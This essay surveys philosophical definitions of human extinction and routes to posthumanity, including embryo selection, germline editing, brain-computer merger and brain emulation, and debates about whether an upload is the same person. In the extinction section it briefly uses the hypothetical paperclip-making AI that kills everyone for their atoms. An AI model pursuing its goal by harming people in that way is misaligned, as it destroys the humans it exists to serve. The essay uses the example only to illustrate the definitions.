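Torres counts at least six types of human extinction. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, defines the three that matter most for arguments about posthumans:

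- **Terminal extinction:** Homo sapiens disappears entirely and forever.
- **Final extinction:** Homo sapiens disappears entirely and forever, and leaves no successors.
- **Normative extinction:** we have successors, but they lack something that successors ought to have.

Final extinction always involves terminal extinction, as Torres notes in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, but terminal extinction can happen without final extinction. Final and normative extinction can't happen together, because normative extinction requires successors and final extinction rules them out.

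The standard example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips illustrates all three. The machine kills everyone to use the atoms in our bodies, which is terminal extinction. It isn't final extinction, because Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor, including the machine that killed us. It is normative extinction for anyone who thinks a universe full of paperclips is worthless. In Torres's other example, machines replace us and go on doing science, playing music and writing poetry, but they have no conscious experience. People who think nothing has value without consciousness would regard this as no better than leaving no successors at all.

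Unlike the absence of living humans, which a thorough enough search could establish, normative extinction depends on a value judgement. Two people might agree on every fact about the machines and still disagree about what successors ought to be like. If the quality the machines are said to lack is consciousness, the two might not even be able to agree on the facts, because there is no accepted test for consciousness in a machine.

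Torres drew these distinctions partly to accuse transhumanists of not caring about terminal extinction. Whether or not the accusation is fair, it relies on a real ambiguity in what "humanity" means. Bostrom has defined "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for Homo sapiens and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. Torres combines such definitions with a minimal account of extinction, under which humanity is extinct if instances of it existed at one time and none exist at a later time. Bostrom's definition would then imply that an AI that killed every person on Earth and continued to exist had not caused human extinction. Under Greaves and MacAskill's definition, the answer would depend on whether the AI counted as our descendant and had at least comparable moral status.

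Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, concludes that "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless until the speaker explains it. That is a little strong, since Torres also grants that most people mean the disappearance of our species, but it is still useful to ask what philosophers mean by "human extinction" when reading them.

Finneron-Burns argues for a narrower definition of humanity than Bostrom's, one that requires human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity would end if uploads replaced us, if a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason, or if everyone led a wretched life. She accepts that anyone who insists on human bodies must explain why bodies matter. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, she suggests that it matters to us that our own kind does science and makes art, even if it makes no difference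 to the universe which species does.

The appeal to kinship is a reasonable answer to people who would accept any intelligent successor as good enough, but making flourishing part of the definition seems like a mistake. Under that definition, humanity would be extinct if eight billion people were alive but miserable, and relieving their misery would reverse the extinction. It is clearer to count the living humans first and then ask how well their lives are going.

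### Four hard cases

In one possible future, everyone uploads and no human bodies remain. In a second, a thousand people live on in a reserve while posthumans run everything else. In a third, everybody has died and only an automatic freezer full of viable human embryos remains. In a fourth, people have descendants, but all of them carry heavily edited genomes.

| Has this happened? | Everyone uploads | A thousand in a reserve | Frozen embryos only | Edited descendants only |
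|---|---|---|---|---|
| No living people of our species | Yes | No | Yes | If they are a new species |
| Terminal extinction | Yes, if it is permanent | No | Unless someone revives them | If they are a new species |
| Pseudoextinction | No | No | No | If they are a new species |
| Genetic extinction | Yes | No | Not while they are viable | Only if little of the genome is left |
| Final extinction | No | No | Unless someone revives them | No |
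| Normative extinction | If uploads lack what matters | No | No | If they lack what matters |

The reserve gets a "no" in every row, which shows the limits of a head count. The tournament's organisers would have recorded this future as extinction, and so would Finneron-Burns if the group were too small to flourish or make any progress. A thousand people may also be too few to last. At the very least, the people in the reserve would be disempowered, meaning that humans have lost control over the future but are still alive.

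Whether the frozen embryos would prevent extinction depends on whether extinction has to last forever. If a machine thawed them after five centuries and raised the children, no people would have existed in the meantime. That satisfies the minimal account of extinction, but it isn't terminal extinction because the species came back. Other things might not come back with it. Finneron-Burns discusses a scenario from the philosopher Johann Frick in which each generation starts with no knowledge of the one before. Frick thinks that the species would survive but that much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. Children raised from the embryos would be in much the same position if they had no other link to us.

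In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) leave open whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but digital emulations of human minds kept running. They chose to focus on human extinction rather than on catastrophes in general, partly because survival seemed a fairly concrete goal that most people could agree on, but they acknowledge that even what counts as survival is open to debate. They cite the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined people replacing themselves with emulations, and the economist Robin Hanson, who described an economy in which modified emulations do most of the work. They suspect that settling the question would make little difference to most current safety research, although it might become important later.

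That is sensible for their purposes, since an engineer trying to stop an AI from killing everyone has the same job either way. But the answer matters a great deal to someone deciding whether universal uploading is a good plan. Biological humans would certainly be extinct, however "humanity" is defined. Whether any person had survived would depend on whether an upload is the same person as the original, which a definition of a species can't settle.

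### Roden's disconnection thesis

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, the philosopher David Roden (2013) starts from Vinge's intelligence explosion and asks what has to happen for posthumans to exist. He thinks a posthuman condition does not presuppose a human essence, some property that all humans have and posthumans would lack. He defines posthumans instead by their independence from human society.

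Roden's definition relies on a broad notion of the human, the "wide human", which includes people and the things bound up with their way of life, such as tools and domestic animals. According to *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018), a robot is a wide human as long as its existence depends on its human-related functions. A welding robot, for example, exists because people build, power and repair it to make cars. Posthumans are agents that come from this network of people and things but have left it through some technical change and can act on their own.

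In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis* (2011), Roden describes posthumans as "wide descendants" who cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. They need not be anybody's biological children. He says "alteration" rather than "enhancement" so that his definition does not assume posthumans would be better than us.

Roden would count a colony of mining robots on an asteroid as posthuman if it learned to make its own parts and stopped taking orders or supplies from Earth, even if none of the robots was cleverer than a person and life on Earth went on as before. Bostrom would call them posthuman only if they had some capacity far beyond ours. The sleeper cured of ageing overnight is posthuman for Bostrom but not for Roden, because they still live among other people.

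On this account, the death of biological humans is neither necessary nor sufficient for a posthuman future. It isn't necessary because the robots in the asteroid colony are posthuman while people still live on Earth. It isn't sufficient because a plague might kill everyone and leave only machines that ran down within weeks. Universal uploading might also produce a world with no biological humans and no posthumans, if the uploads kept human institutions going and so remained wide humans. Extinction is therefore not part of Roden's definition of posthumans, just as it isn't part of Bostrom's. A critic could choose a definition that requires extinction, but would then have to explain why the robots on the asteroid become posthuman only when the last person on Earth dies.

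Disconnection could still be dangerous, because beings that need nothing from human society have one less reason to keep it going. In his book *Posthuman Life*, Roden also argues that we can't set limits in advance on how strange posthuman experience might be. If he is right, people could not be sure beforehand that their successors would have whatever successors ought to have.

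## Becoming posthuman by changing genes and bodies

Someone who becomes posthuman through genetic change still has a living body and human ancestors, so biological humans would seem to have least to fear from this route. This route is also the slowest. Companies already sell tests that help parents choose among embryos, but the gains are small, and the methods that might produce a posthuman have only been proposed.

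### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often gives a couple several embryos. A laboratory can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as height or IQ. The couple then use the scores to choose which embryo to implant. This doesn't change any DNA, so they could have had the same child by chance without the test.

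How much they gain depends on how many embryos they have and how widely the predictions differ:

expected gain = s · e(n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the predicted trait among sibling embryos, and e(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws lies above the mean, on average, which is 1.54 for ten draws. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, applied this reasoning to intelligence. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that reproduces their figures, reports that they set s at 7.5 IQ points, simulated ten million couples, and found that choosing the best of ten embryos gained 11.5 points.

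That figure assumes a test that captures all the relevant genetic differences between siblings, which nobody has. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* describes a simulation with a less accurate score, in which the best of ten gained 6 points. That implies an s of about 3.9, and the formula then gives the gains for other numbers of embryos:

| Embryos | Gain in IQ points if s = 7.5 | Gain in IQ points if s = 3.9 |
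|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

When people retake an IQ test after a month, their scores change by 8 points on average. Parents would therefore probably never notice a 6-point gain in their own child, although the gain would still be real across a whole population.

IVF patients can expect a smaller gain than the table suggests. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 3 points with the scores available then. But a typical patient has only about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing, may not implant or may be lost to miscarriage. Accounting for these limits lowered the estimate to 0.39 points in one group of patients and 0.68 in another.

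Scores have improved since then. *How to Make Superbabies* puts the gain from Heliospect, the first company to offer selection specifically for enhancement, at 3 to 7 IQ points, depending mostly on the number of embryos. Its competitor Nucleus Genomics advertises a model that projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, from November 2026. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the highest is only about 7 points above the average. The equivalent gap between highest and lowest in Shulman and Bostrom's simulation was 23 points.

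The genetics researcher Porneso (2026) reports in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional organisations have called the promise of smarter children premature and reckless, but that scientists are divided.

Even if the tests work as advertised, embryo selection would raise IQ slowly because human generations are long. If every couple in a country chose the best of ten embryos and each 30-year generation gained 7 points, average IQ would rise by a little over 2 points a decade. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, it rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century without any selection. That rise is not regarded as having produced a new species. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

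### Editing embryos and breeding cells

Germline editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so the change can pass to later generations. Unlike selection, it can give a child variants that neither parent carries. The rough notes *embryo editing*, which use effect sizes from 2015, estimate that thirty edits would add about 13.5 IQ points, or a bit less than half a point each.

The real gain would probably be much smaller. Anyone who picks the thirty largest effects from a noisy study will pick some that look large by chance. Also, many variants that predict intelligence don't cause it but lie near the variant that does, and editing the wrong one would not raise intelligence. Each edit also risks damaging DNA elsewhere. Companies are still working on simpler problems. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New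 York company testing whether it can safely repair genes that cause disease.

Carl Shulman described a more powerful method, iterated embryo selection, in 2009. It would breed several generations in the laboratory before anyone was born:

1. Create a set of embryos, read their DNA and select the best.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
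4. Repeat until the changes are large enough, then implant an embryo.

Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the new eggs and sperm would mature in six months or less, so ten rounds might take about five years. The EA Forum's entry on *iterated embryo selection* estimates that the method could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations, each of which is 15 points on the IQ scale. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. Such people would be posthuman by his definition.

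The main technical obstacle is step 2. The EA Forum entry cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells. Parents may also not want the result. The laboratory would probably need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the couple raising them and more closely related to one another. Crossing the final embryos with the couple's own cells would make the children more closely related to the couple but undo most of the gain.

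Rounds of six months would not be enough for an intelligence explosion, because embryos don't do research. The scientists running the tenth round would be no cleverer than they were in the first, and they would have to wait some 25 years for the children to grow up and help. *New Paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Shulman had been a research fellow, still suggested that the method might make people clever enough to affect how the development of AI turned out. It left open whether the effect would be good or bad, because cleverer people might build dangerous AI sooner as well as understand it better.

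### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

David Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, thinks people could avoid waiting for generations of redesigned children by editing their own genes and bodies. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) accepts that if each generation designed cleverer children, who then designed cleverer children of their own, the process would take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years". He expects a faster version later this century, in which "biohackers" would change genes in their own brains, one at a time at first and eventually by the hundred, and use their improved minds to plan the next changes. They might also grow new neurons and reshape their skulls to make room.

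Pearce gives an example of how this could go wrong. Mice with extra copies of a gene called NR2B learn better, but they also seem to feel more pain. A person who copied the experiment might add a variant of a second gene to dull the pain, and would then have to deal with that variant's side effects. Pearce expects software to help, but it can predict only the side effects that someone has data on, and he admits that proper trials in people would take decades. Even a very clever designer would have to wait for an edit's effects to appear in the body. This is Thorstad's bottleneck objection, and it is stronger here than for software. It is also unclear how much new genes could do for an adult brain, since many genes that affect intelligence act while the brain is growing.

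Pearce prefers this route partly because he thinks that digital computers are not conscious and that a full superintelligence would have to be conscious. He sees AI as a tool that helps people edit themselves. If he is wrong about the need for consciousness, an AI good enough at designing genomes to drive his cycle of self-editing could probably improve itself sooner than it could improve people, because a program can test a change to its code without waiting for a body to respond.

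His forecast for biological humans is "symbiosis with AI followed by metamorphosis, not simple replacement". Nobody has to die for this to happen, but he expects the old kind of human to disappear. He writes that humanity may grow up as children do, with the consequence that "archaic humans become extinct". He adds that many transhumanists are aiming for the extinction of "Darwinian life", though they don't put it so provocatively. He regards conserving human nature as the greatest threat to the future of sentient life, because people are violent and now have weapons of mass destruction. The comparison with children works only if everyone grows up, and when he makes it he doesn't explain what would happen to adults who refused to be edited.

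### When altered people would be a new species

In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, the philosopher Rueda (2022) writes that members of a species generally share ancestry, similar genomes and the potential to interbreed. None of these determines how many genetic edits would make someone a member of a new species.

Embryo selection is unlikely to create a new species. It only rearranges variants that people already carry, so even a child of iterated selection would have an unusual combination of ordinary human genes and could presumably have children with anyone. Gene editing could go further. Rueda mentions adding genes from other animals, and Pearce imagines whole designer chromosomes.

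Whether posthumans could have fertile children with unaltered humans depends more on the kind of genetic change than on the number of changes. Horses have 64 chromosomes and donkeys have 62, and their offspring, mules, are nearly always sterile because the chromosomes don't pair up properly when mules make eggs or sperm. A posthuman with rearranged chromosomes might also have sterile children with an unaltered partner, while someone with ten thousand single-letter edits might have fertile ones. Even chromosome changes don't always prevent people from having children. Some healthy people have 45 chromosomes instead of 46 because two have fused, and many of them are parents.

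Suppose 1 per cent of babies receive a genetic edit that does not affect how many children they later have. Unaltered humans would not die out as a result. If the edited people have children with unaltered people, the edit stays at about the same frequency and humanity remains one species. If they have children only with one another, they may in time become a separate species alongside the unaltered 99 per cent.

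Unaltered humans would disappear only if everyone chose altered children or if the altered outcompeted the unaltered. If everyone chose altered children and the changes were large enough, the result would be pseudoextinction. Universal choice looks unlikely at present. In surveys cited by the EA Forum entry, between 13 and 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence, although approval of IVF was also low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* doubts that more than about a tenth of Americans would ever use IVF in order to select embryos. Still, some families are already paying for a possible genetic advantage, and D'Agostino (2026) writes in *Optimized Offspring* that the effects of embryo editing on the species are still unclear.

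### Whether humanity could have a duty to die out

Rueda thinks a posthuman species is biologically possible in the very long term, so he asks whether anyone has reason to create it. He starts from the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that people who are going to have a child should choose, of the children they could have, the one with the best prospects of a good life. Rueda applies this to humanity as a whole. Most people want humanity to have descendants, he argues, and those descendants should be posthuman if posthumans would have longer, healthier and happier lives than humans. He calls this the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, a duty to direct enhancement towards beings whose existence is substantially more valuable than ours.

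Many supporters of enhancement want only healthier or cleverer people and would regard a new species as an unintended side effect. Rueda replies that anyone who cares about the distant future has to weigh the effects they foresee as well as the ones they intend.

He then asks whether the principle implies a duty of self-extinction. If a posthuman life contained twice as much well-being as a human one, a posthuman population slightly more than half the size of a human population would contain more well-being in total. A classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total and doesn't mind who enjoys it, should prefer the posthumans. Rueda argues that, on this view, human extinction could be a duty and an act of collective altruism. He means the end of humanity as a group, which he distinguishes from people dying. He answers the objection that beings who don't exist have no interests by citing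 R. M. Hare, who held that a utilitarian of the older sort should count the interest possible happy people have in existing.

This utilitarian argument favours replacing humans only if humans and posthumans cannot coexist. If they can, good human lives add to total welfare, and a utilitarian should want them to continue. Rueda says the ultimate goal of his principle is complete substitution, but as he states it, the principle requires only that posthumans come to exist. To justify extinction, he would need to add that humans take up resources or places that posthumans would use better.

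Rueda himself rejects the duty, for other reasons. He expects much of the population to refuse, so humans and posthumans would coexist, perhaps with new hierarchies or violence between them. Defenders could say that good policy would ease the transition and that a mixed world is still better than one without posthumans. Rueda answers that partial replacement would fall short of the principle's goal and still be very disruptive.

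He also thinks the project would be unfair to the generations that paid for it. They would divert money from problems such as poverty and climate change to benefit beings who might never exist, since an asteroid or a nuclear war could end the project halfway. A utilitarian might accept even these sacrifices if there were enough posthumans with wonderful enough lives, but Rueda thinks it would be irrational to risk so much for such an uncertain outcome.

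Rueda's last objection is that posthumans might not value what we had designed them to have. He calls this the alignment problem, though it has nothing to do with controlling AI. Bostrom has argued that we already value health and intelligence, so we have reason to want much more of both. But Rueda points out that Bostrom also thinks we can imagine posthuman capacities no better than a chimpanzee can imagine ours. Posthumans might even be dissatisfied with their own well-being and seek extinction in turn, to make way for something better.

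This last objection is the strongest of the three. Someone who expects an enormous benefit can always say it outweighs the costs of getting there, but Rueda questions whether we could recognise the benefit. Still, he shows only that we don't know that posthuman lives would be better, not that they would be worse. He concludes that extinction through enhancement is not a duty and that a full programme of posthuman evolution is ethically flawed. He does not solve the problem that moderate enhancements might also add up to a new species in the very long run, without anyone having decided to create it.

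### Thiel's hesitation

Peter Thiel, whose investment firm Founders Fund backs Nucleus, wants people to change their bodies far more than embryo selection would allow. In June 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him about people in AI who hope for a successor species or a merger of mind and machine, and whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, then said that he didn't know and that the question contained many others. Douthat then asked whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said yes. He added that he wanted people to be able to transform their hearts, minds and entire bodies. Uploading appealed to him less, and he said, "I'd rather have my body."

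Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, interprets this as Thiel wanting a new species to take over the world, and classes his view as "pro-extinctionism". WNG's opinion piece *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist* insists that of course he wants the human race to survive. Thiel's words don't settle which reading is right, because "the human race" could mean Homo sapiens or whatever we turn into. Since he hopes to become something very different, he has a reason to pause over which one he is being asked about. Torres is right that the bodies Thiel describes might no longer be those of our species. But wanting a new body for yourself, or for anyone who would like one, is different from wanting people who keep their old bodies to disappear, which Thiel did not say he wanted.

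## Becoming posthuman by merging with machines or uploading the mind

Ray Kurzweil cares less than Thiel about keeping his biological body. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he suggested that people think of themselves as an evolving pattern rather than a particular collection of molecules, and he expected that pattern to move gradually onto better hardware. If he is right about what a person is, biological humans could disappear without anyone dying; otherwise, the process could kill everyone who went through it.

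### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil expected in 2005 that by about 2040 a computer would be able to run a copy of a particular person's brain. He didn't think most people would move across in one go, though. They would get neural implants, then better ones, and the non-biological part of each mind would grow until it did most of the thinking. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he kept 2045 as the date of the Singularity. He expects tiny robots to enter the brain through its capillaries during the 2030s and connect its outer layer, the neocortex, to artificial neurons in remote computers. (He had also expected such robots to be scanning brains from the inside in the 2020s. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that the brain has no room for them.)

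In a person merged with a machine, the brain would matter less and less because it stays the same while the machine part grows. If the two start out equal and the machine part doubles every year, the brain would do about a thousandth of the thinking after ten years and about a millionth after twenty. Kurzweil expects a millionfold expansion of intelligence by 2045.

He still calls the result human because the new intelligence would come out of human civilisation and reflect its values, and because he thinks our species has always gone beyond its limits. Both points could be true of a world with no living Homo sapiens, so they don't show that the species survives. But merging doesn't end the species, at least at first. A woman whose brain does a millionth of her thinking has the same body and genome as before, and she could still have children. She would stop being a biological human only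 when her body died, and by then she might not think it worth keeping alive.

It is also unclear whether the machine would be part of her. Access to a library, for example, doesn't make a person's mind a million times larger. The answer depends largely on how closely the brain and the machine work together, which in turn depends on how much information can pass between them.

### Altman, Musk and Amodei

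Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has argued for merging with machines since a 2017 blog post, according to *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round* (Gülen, 2026). He called a merge probably our best-case scenario. He reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people and machines should become one team. Otherwise, humans might be only the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. Merging, as he loosely defined it, could mean putting electrodes in the brain or becoming very close friends with a chatbot.

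Elon Musk founded the brain-implant company Neuralink for a similar reason. He has compared people living beside a superintelligence to house cats, and he wants a "symbiosis" with AI instead.

The two men's companies can do much less. Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. It lets paralysed people move a cursor and play computer games by thinking about moving, which helps them greatly but does not make them cleverer. About twenty people had joined the company's trials by early 2026.

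Altman's company, Merge Labs, has achieved less so far. It raised $252 million in its first large funding round, with OpenAI as the largest investor, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reports that the founders say they will start by using ultrasound to detect what neurons are doing, with added proteins to strengthen the signal. They hope to avoid brain surgery.

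Even a perfect interface might not give Altman the safety he wants. Connecting people to a machine doesn't make it share their goals, and a hostile machine would gain direct access to their brains. A human partner would also slow down a machine that thinks much faster than people do, so machines without human partners would have an advantage in any competition.

Dario Amodei, the CEO of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, is more wary. He published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI, on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). In it, he writes that "digital human minds instantiated in software" might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations, but that they also carry risks he finds "disquieting". He doesn't name the risks. The remark comes in a list of things that could go wrong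 even if humanity deals with every other danger in the essay.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, cites this passage and presents both Altman and Amodei as examples of pro-extinctionism by transforming people instead of building machines to displace them. Torres adds that Amodei must want to overcome the risks, because transcendence is the ultimate goal. Amodei does hope that radical changes to human biology will turn out well. But one sentence about uploads in a list of worries is weak evidence that he wants humans to give up their bodies.

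### How uploading would work

An upload has to reproduce a mind's internal workings as well as its behavior. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define a simulation as a model that gives the same outputs as the original by whatever means, and an emulation as one that produces them through the same internal steps. Their example of a simulation is a chatbot trained on someone's diary. It could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer would either have the memory or report that it had none.

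The most developed plan for emulating a brain has four steps:

1. Preserve the brain with chemicals that fix its structure in place.
2. Cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
3. Use software to line up the images, trace every neuron from slice to slice and find the synapses, the points where neurons pass signals to one another. People then correct the mistakes.
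4. Give each neuron a set of equations, connect the neurons according to the map, and run the model in a real or virtual body.

Step 2 destroys the brain. Scanners that work from outside the skull can't pick out single neurons, let alone synapses, and electron beams can't pass through centimetres of tissue, so the brain has to be sliced. A brain 15 centimetres long would make five million slices at 30 nanometres each. Newer methods use X-rays on thicker sections, or swell the tissue until a light microscope can show the synapses, but these also require a dead brain.

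Even step 1 may be fatal. Torres notes that Altman signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains for later uploading. In 2018, Nectome described its planned procedure as 100 per cent fatal, because the chemicals have to enter the bloodstream while the patient is alive and under anaesthetic. The company intended the procedure for terminally ill people.

Step 4 is the least certain. A map of the connections doesn't show how strong each one is or how easily each neuron fires, and electron microscopy captures little about the molecules that determine both. In a small animal, researchers can record the neurons while the animal is alive and adjust the equations to match. But the best attempts to record a whole brain at once have reached only about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in a roundworm. For a human, engineers would have to rely mainly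 on the structure of dead tissue to work out what the neurons do, using rules they hope to learn from worms, fish and flies. Zanichelli and colleagues add that nobody knows which biological details an emulation can leave out.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined uploading a mind in a single operation while the patient stays awake. A robot surgeon opens the skull and measures the top layer of the brain with sensors in its hand. It writes a program that behaves as that layer does, and the patient gets a button for switching between the program and the living tissue. Once she can't tell the difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer and moves on to the next. Eventually the skull is empty and the program has replaced her whole brain. The surgeon lifts out its hand, the old body goes into spasms and dies, and the patient wakes in a new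 body of her choice.

Moravec's operation destroys the brain as thoroughly as the slicing does, but the patient's experience continues without a gap, which matters a good deal to some philosophers.

### Maps and models in 2026

The largest complete brain map covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Its makers published it in September 2026, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest to date. It contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*. Researchers have mapped only fragments of larger brains:

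| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Largest map showing synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | whole nervous system, in about ten animals |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, with about 16,000 cells |

The human fragment is 0.00007 per cent of a brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. Much of the work is checking. The fly map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. At the same rate per neuron, mapping a human brain would take nearly 23 million years of labour.

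The cost of mapping neurons is falling quickly. Each neuron cost about $16,500 to map in the original roundworm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost heading towards $1 by 2030. Mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 a neuron and $86 billion at $1. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, thinks that new ways of labelling and tracing neurons could already make it possible to map a whole mouse brain in about five years for about $100 million. A 2023 estimate had put the cost of having people proofread a mouse brain map at $7 billion to $21 billion, before any other expenses.

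The images of a human brain would fill between 1 and 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a shorter version of their report, that running a model of the brain would take about 10^19 operations a second. In 2005, Kurzweil gave the same figure for uploading, but he was much less accurate about scanning, which is the harder problem.

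Computers can already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120th of natural speed. Schons explains that the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, at most a fifth of the real number. Others have since tested networks with more connections. Futurism's *Computer Brain* describes one on the JUPITER supercomputer with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, which matches the human cortex, and *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a whole-brain simulator with the same number of connections.

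The most detailed large brain model simulates a mouse's cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and tracks electrical changes within the branches of each cell. But according to the Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the team built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it isn't a copy of any particular mouse. The Fudan model isn't a copy of its author either, since an MRI scan can't show his synapses. An upload has to reproduce one individual, and nobody has come close to that for a mammal.

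In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) claimed that his company, Eon Systems, had uploaded a fly by using an existing map of a fly's brain to control a virtual body. The team set the strength of each connection by counting synapses, marked which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and gave the neurons a simple rule for when to fire. Andregg reported 91 per cent "behavior accuracy".

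Neuroscientists were unconvinced. In *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, critics ask how the simulated brain could steer the body without a model of the nerve cord, and whether it had the activity patterns that researchers associate with working memory in flies. Even Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed standards of success. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that, two weeks after the announcement, another team showed that a network based on a worm's wiring could also control a virtual fly. A virtual fly's ability to walk is therefore poor evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain.

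Schons thinks readers of his essay could plausibly live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within the next few decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate and describes such a simulation as a matter of "when, not if". According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*, mapping every synapse in a human brain is currently far beyond what is technically or economically feasible.

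An intelligence explosion could bring uploading sooner than all these dates. It could also mean that uploading arrives only after superintelligence, a possibility reflected in the title of *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Machines would then offer people the procedure, and people would depend on them to judge whether it was safe.

### Whether the upload is the same person

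After Moravec's operation, the patient might be a new person with the old one's memories. She would remember her childhood and the surgeon's hand, so she would tell everyone that the operation had worked whether or not the original patient had survived.

Moravec thought that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body. If the process continues, the person survives, and the rest is "mere jelly". This view explains why we survive the constant replacement of our atoms. It also fits how most readers understand stories in which two people wake up with each other's memories and personalities, which is that the two have swapped bodies.

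*A Better Life Through Information Technology* (DeLashmutt, 2006) objects on theological grounds that Moravec and Kurzweil reduce a person's spiritual, material and social life to patterns that any suitable hardware could carry. Moravec and Kurzweil could answer that the pattern includes whatever the body and other people contribute to it. Copies are harder for them to deal with. Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ* points out that digital people could be copied like any other software. If a future scanner left the original unharmed, two people would have the same pattern. One could be in pain while the other felt fine, so they would be different people. Having the same pattern as you therefore can't be enough to make someone you.

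Other philosophers, including Eric Olson, hold that a person is an organism. A human animal is sitting in your chair, and it has a working brain, so presumably it thinks. If you were something other than that animal, two things would be thinking your thoughts, and you would have no way of knowing which of them you were. It is simpler to suppose that you are the animal. An animal can't move into a computer. If someone sliced up a cat's brain and ran a model of it, the cat would be dead, and the program running the model would not be that cat.

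Brain transplants are the main difficulty for this view. If surgeons moved your cerebrum, the part of the brain that does the thinking, into another body, nearly everyone would say that you had gone with it. Olson has to say that you stayed behind in the mindless body. One could avoid this by holding that a person is a living brain, but a living brain can't survive slicing either.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers offers the best argument for optimism about surviving uploading. Suppose doctors replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain every month with circuits that do the same job, until no living brain tissue is left after 100 months. Dave surely survives the first month, since people survive losing more brain tissue than that in a stroke, and the second month is no different. If Dave is the same person after each step as before it, he is the same person at the end. Chalmers then imagines the steps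 taking place over hours or seconds. It is hard to see why speed should determine whether Dave survives, so quick uploading might preserve him too. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading and much less sure that they would survive the destructive scan.

However, small steps can mislead, because removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet eventually there is no heap. The objection from copying is more serious. Engineers could have built the same machine that exists after the 100 months in an afternoon, from a harmless scan. Dave would then be standing next to it and would object if anybody tried to dispose of him. Kurzweil raised this problem in 2005 and admitted it was a dilemma.

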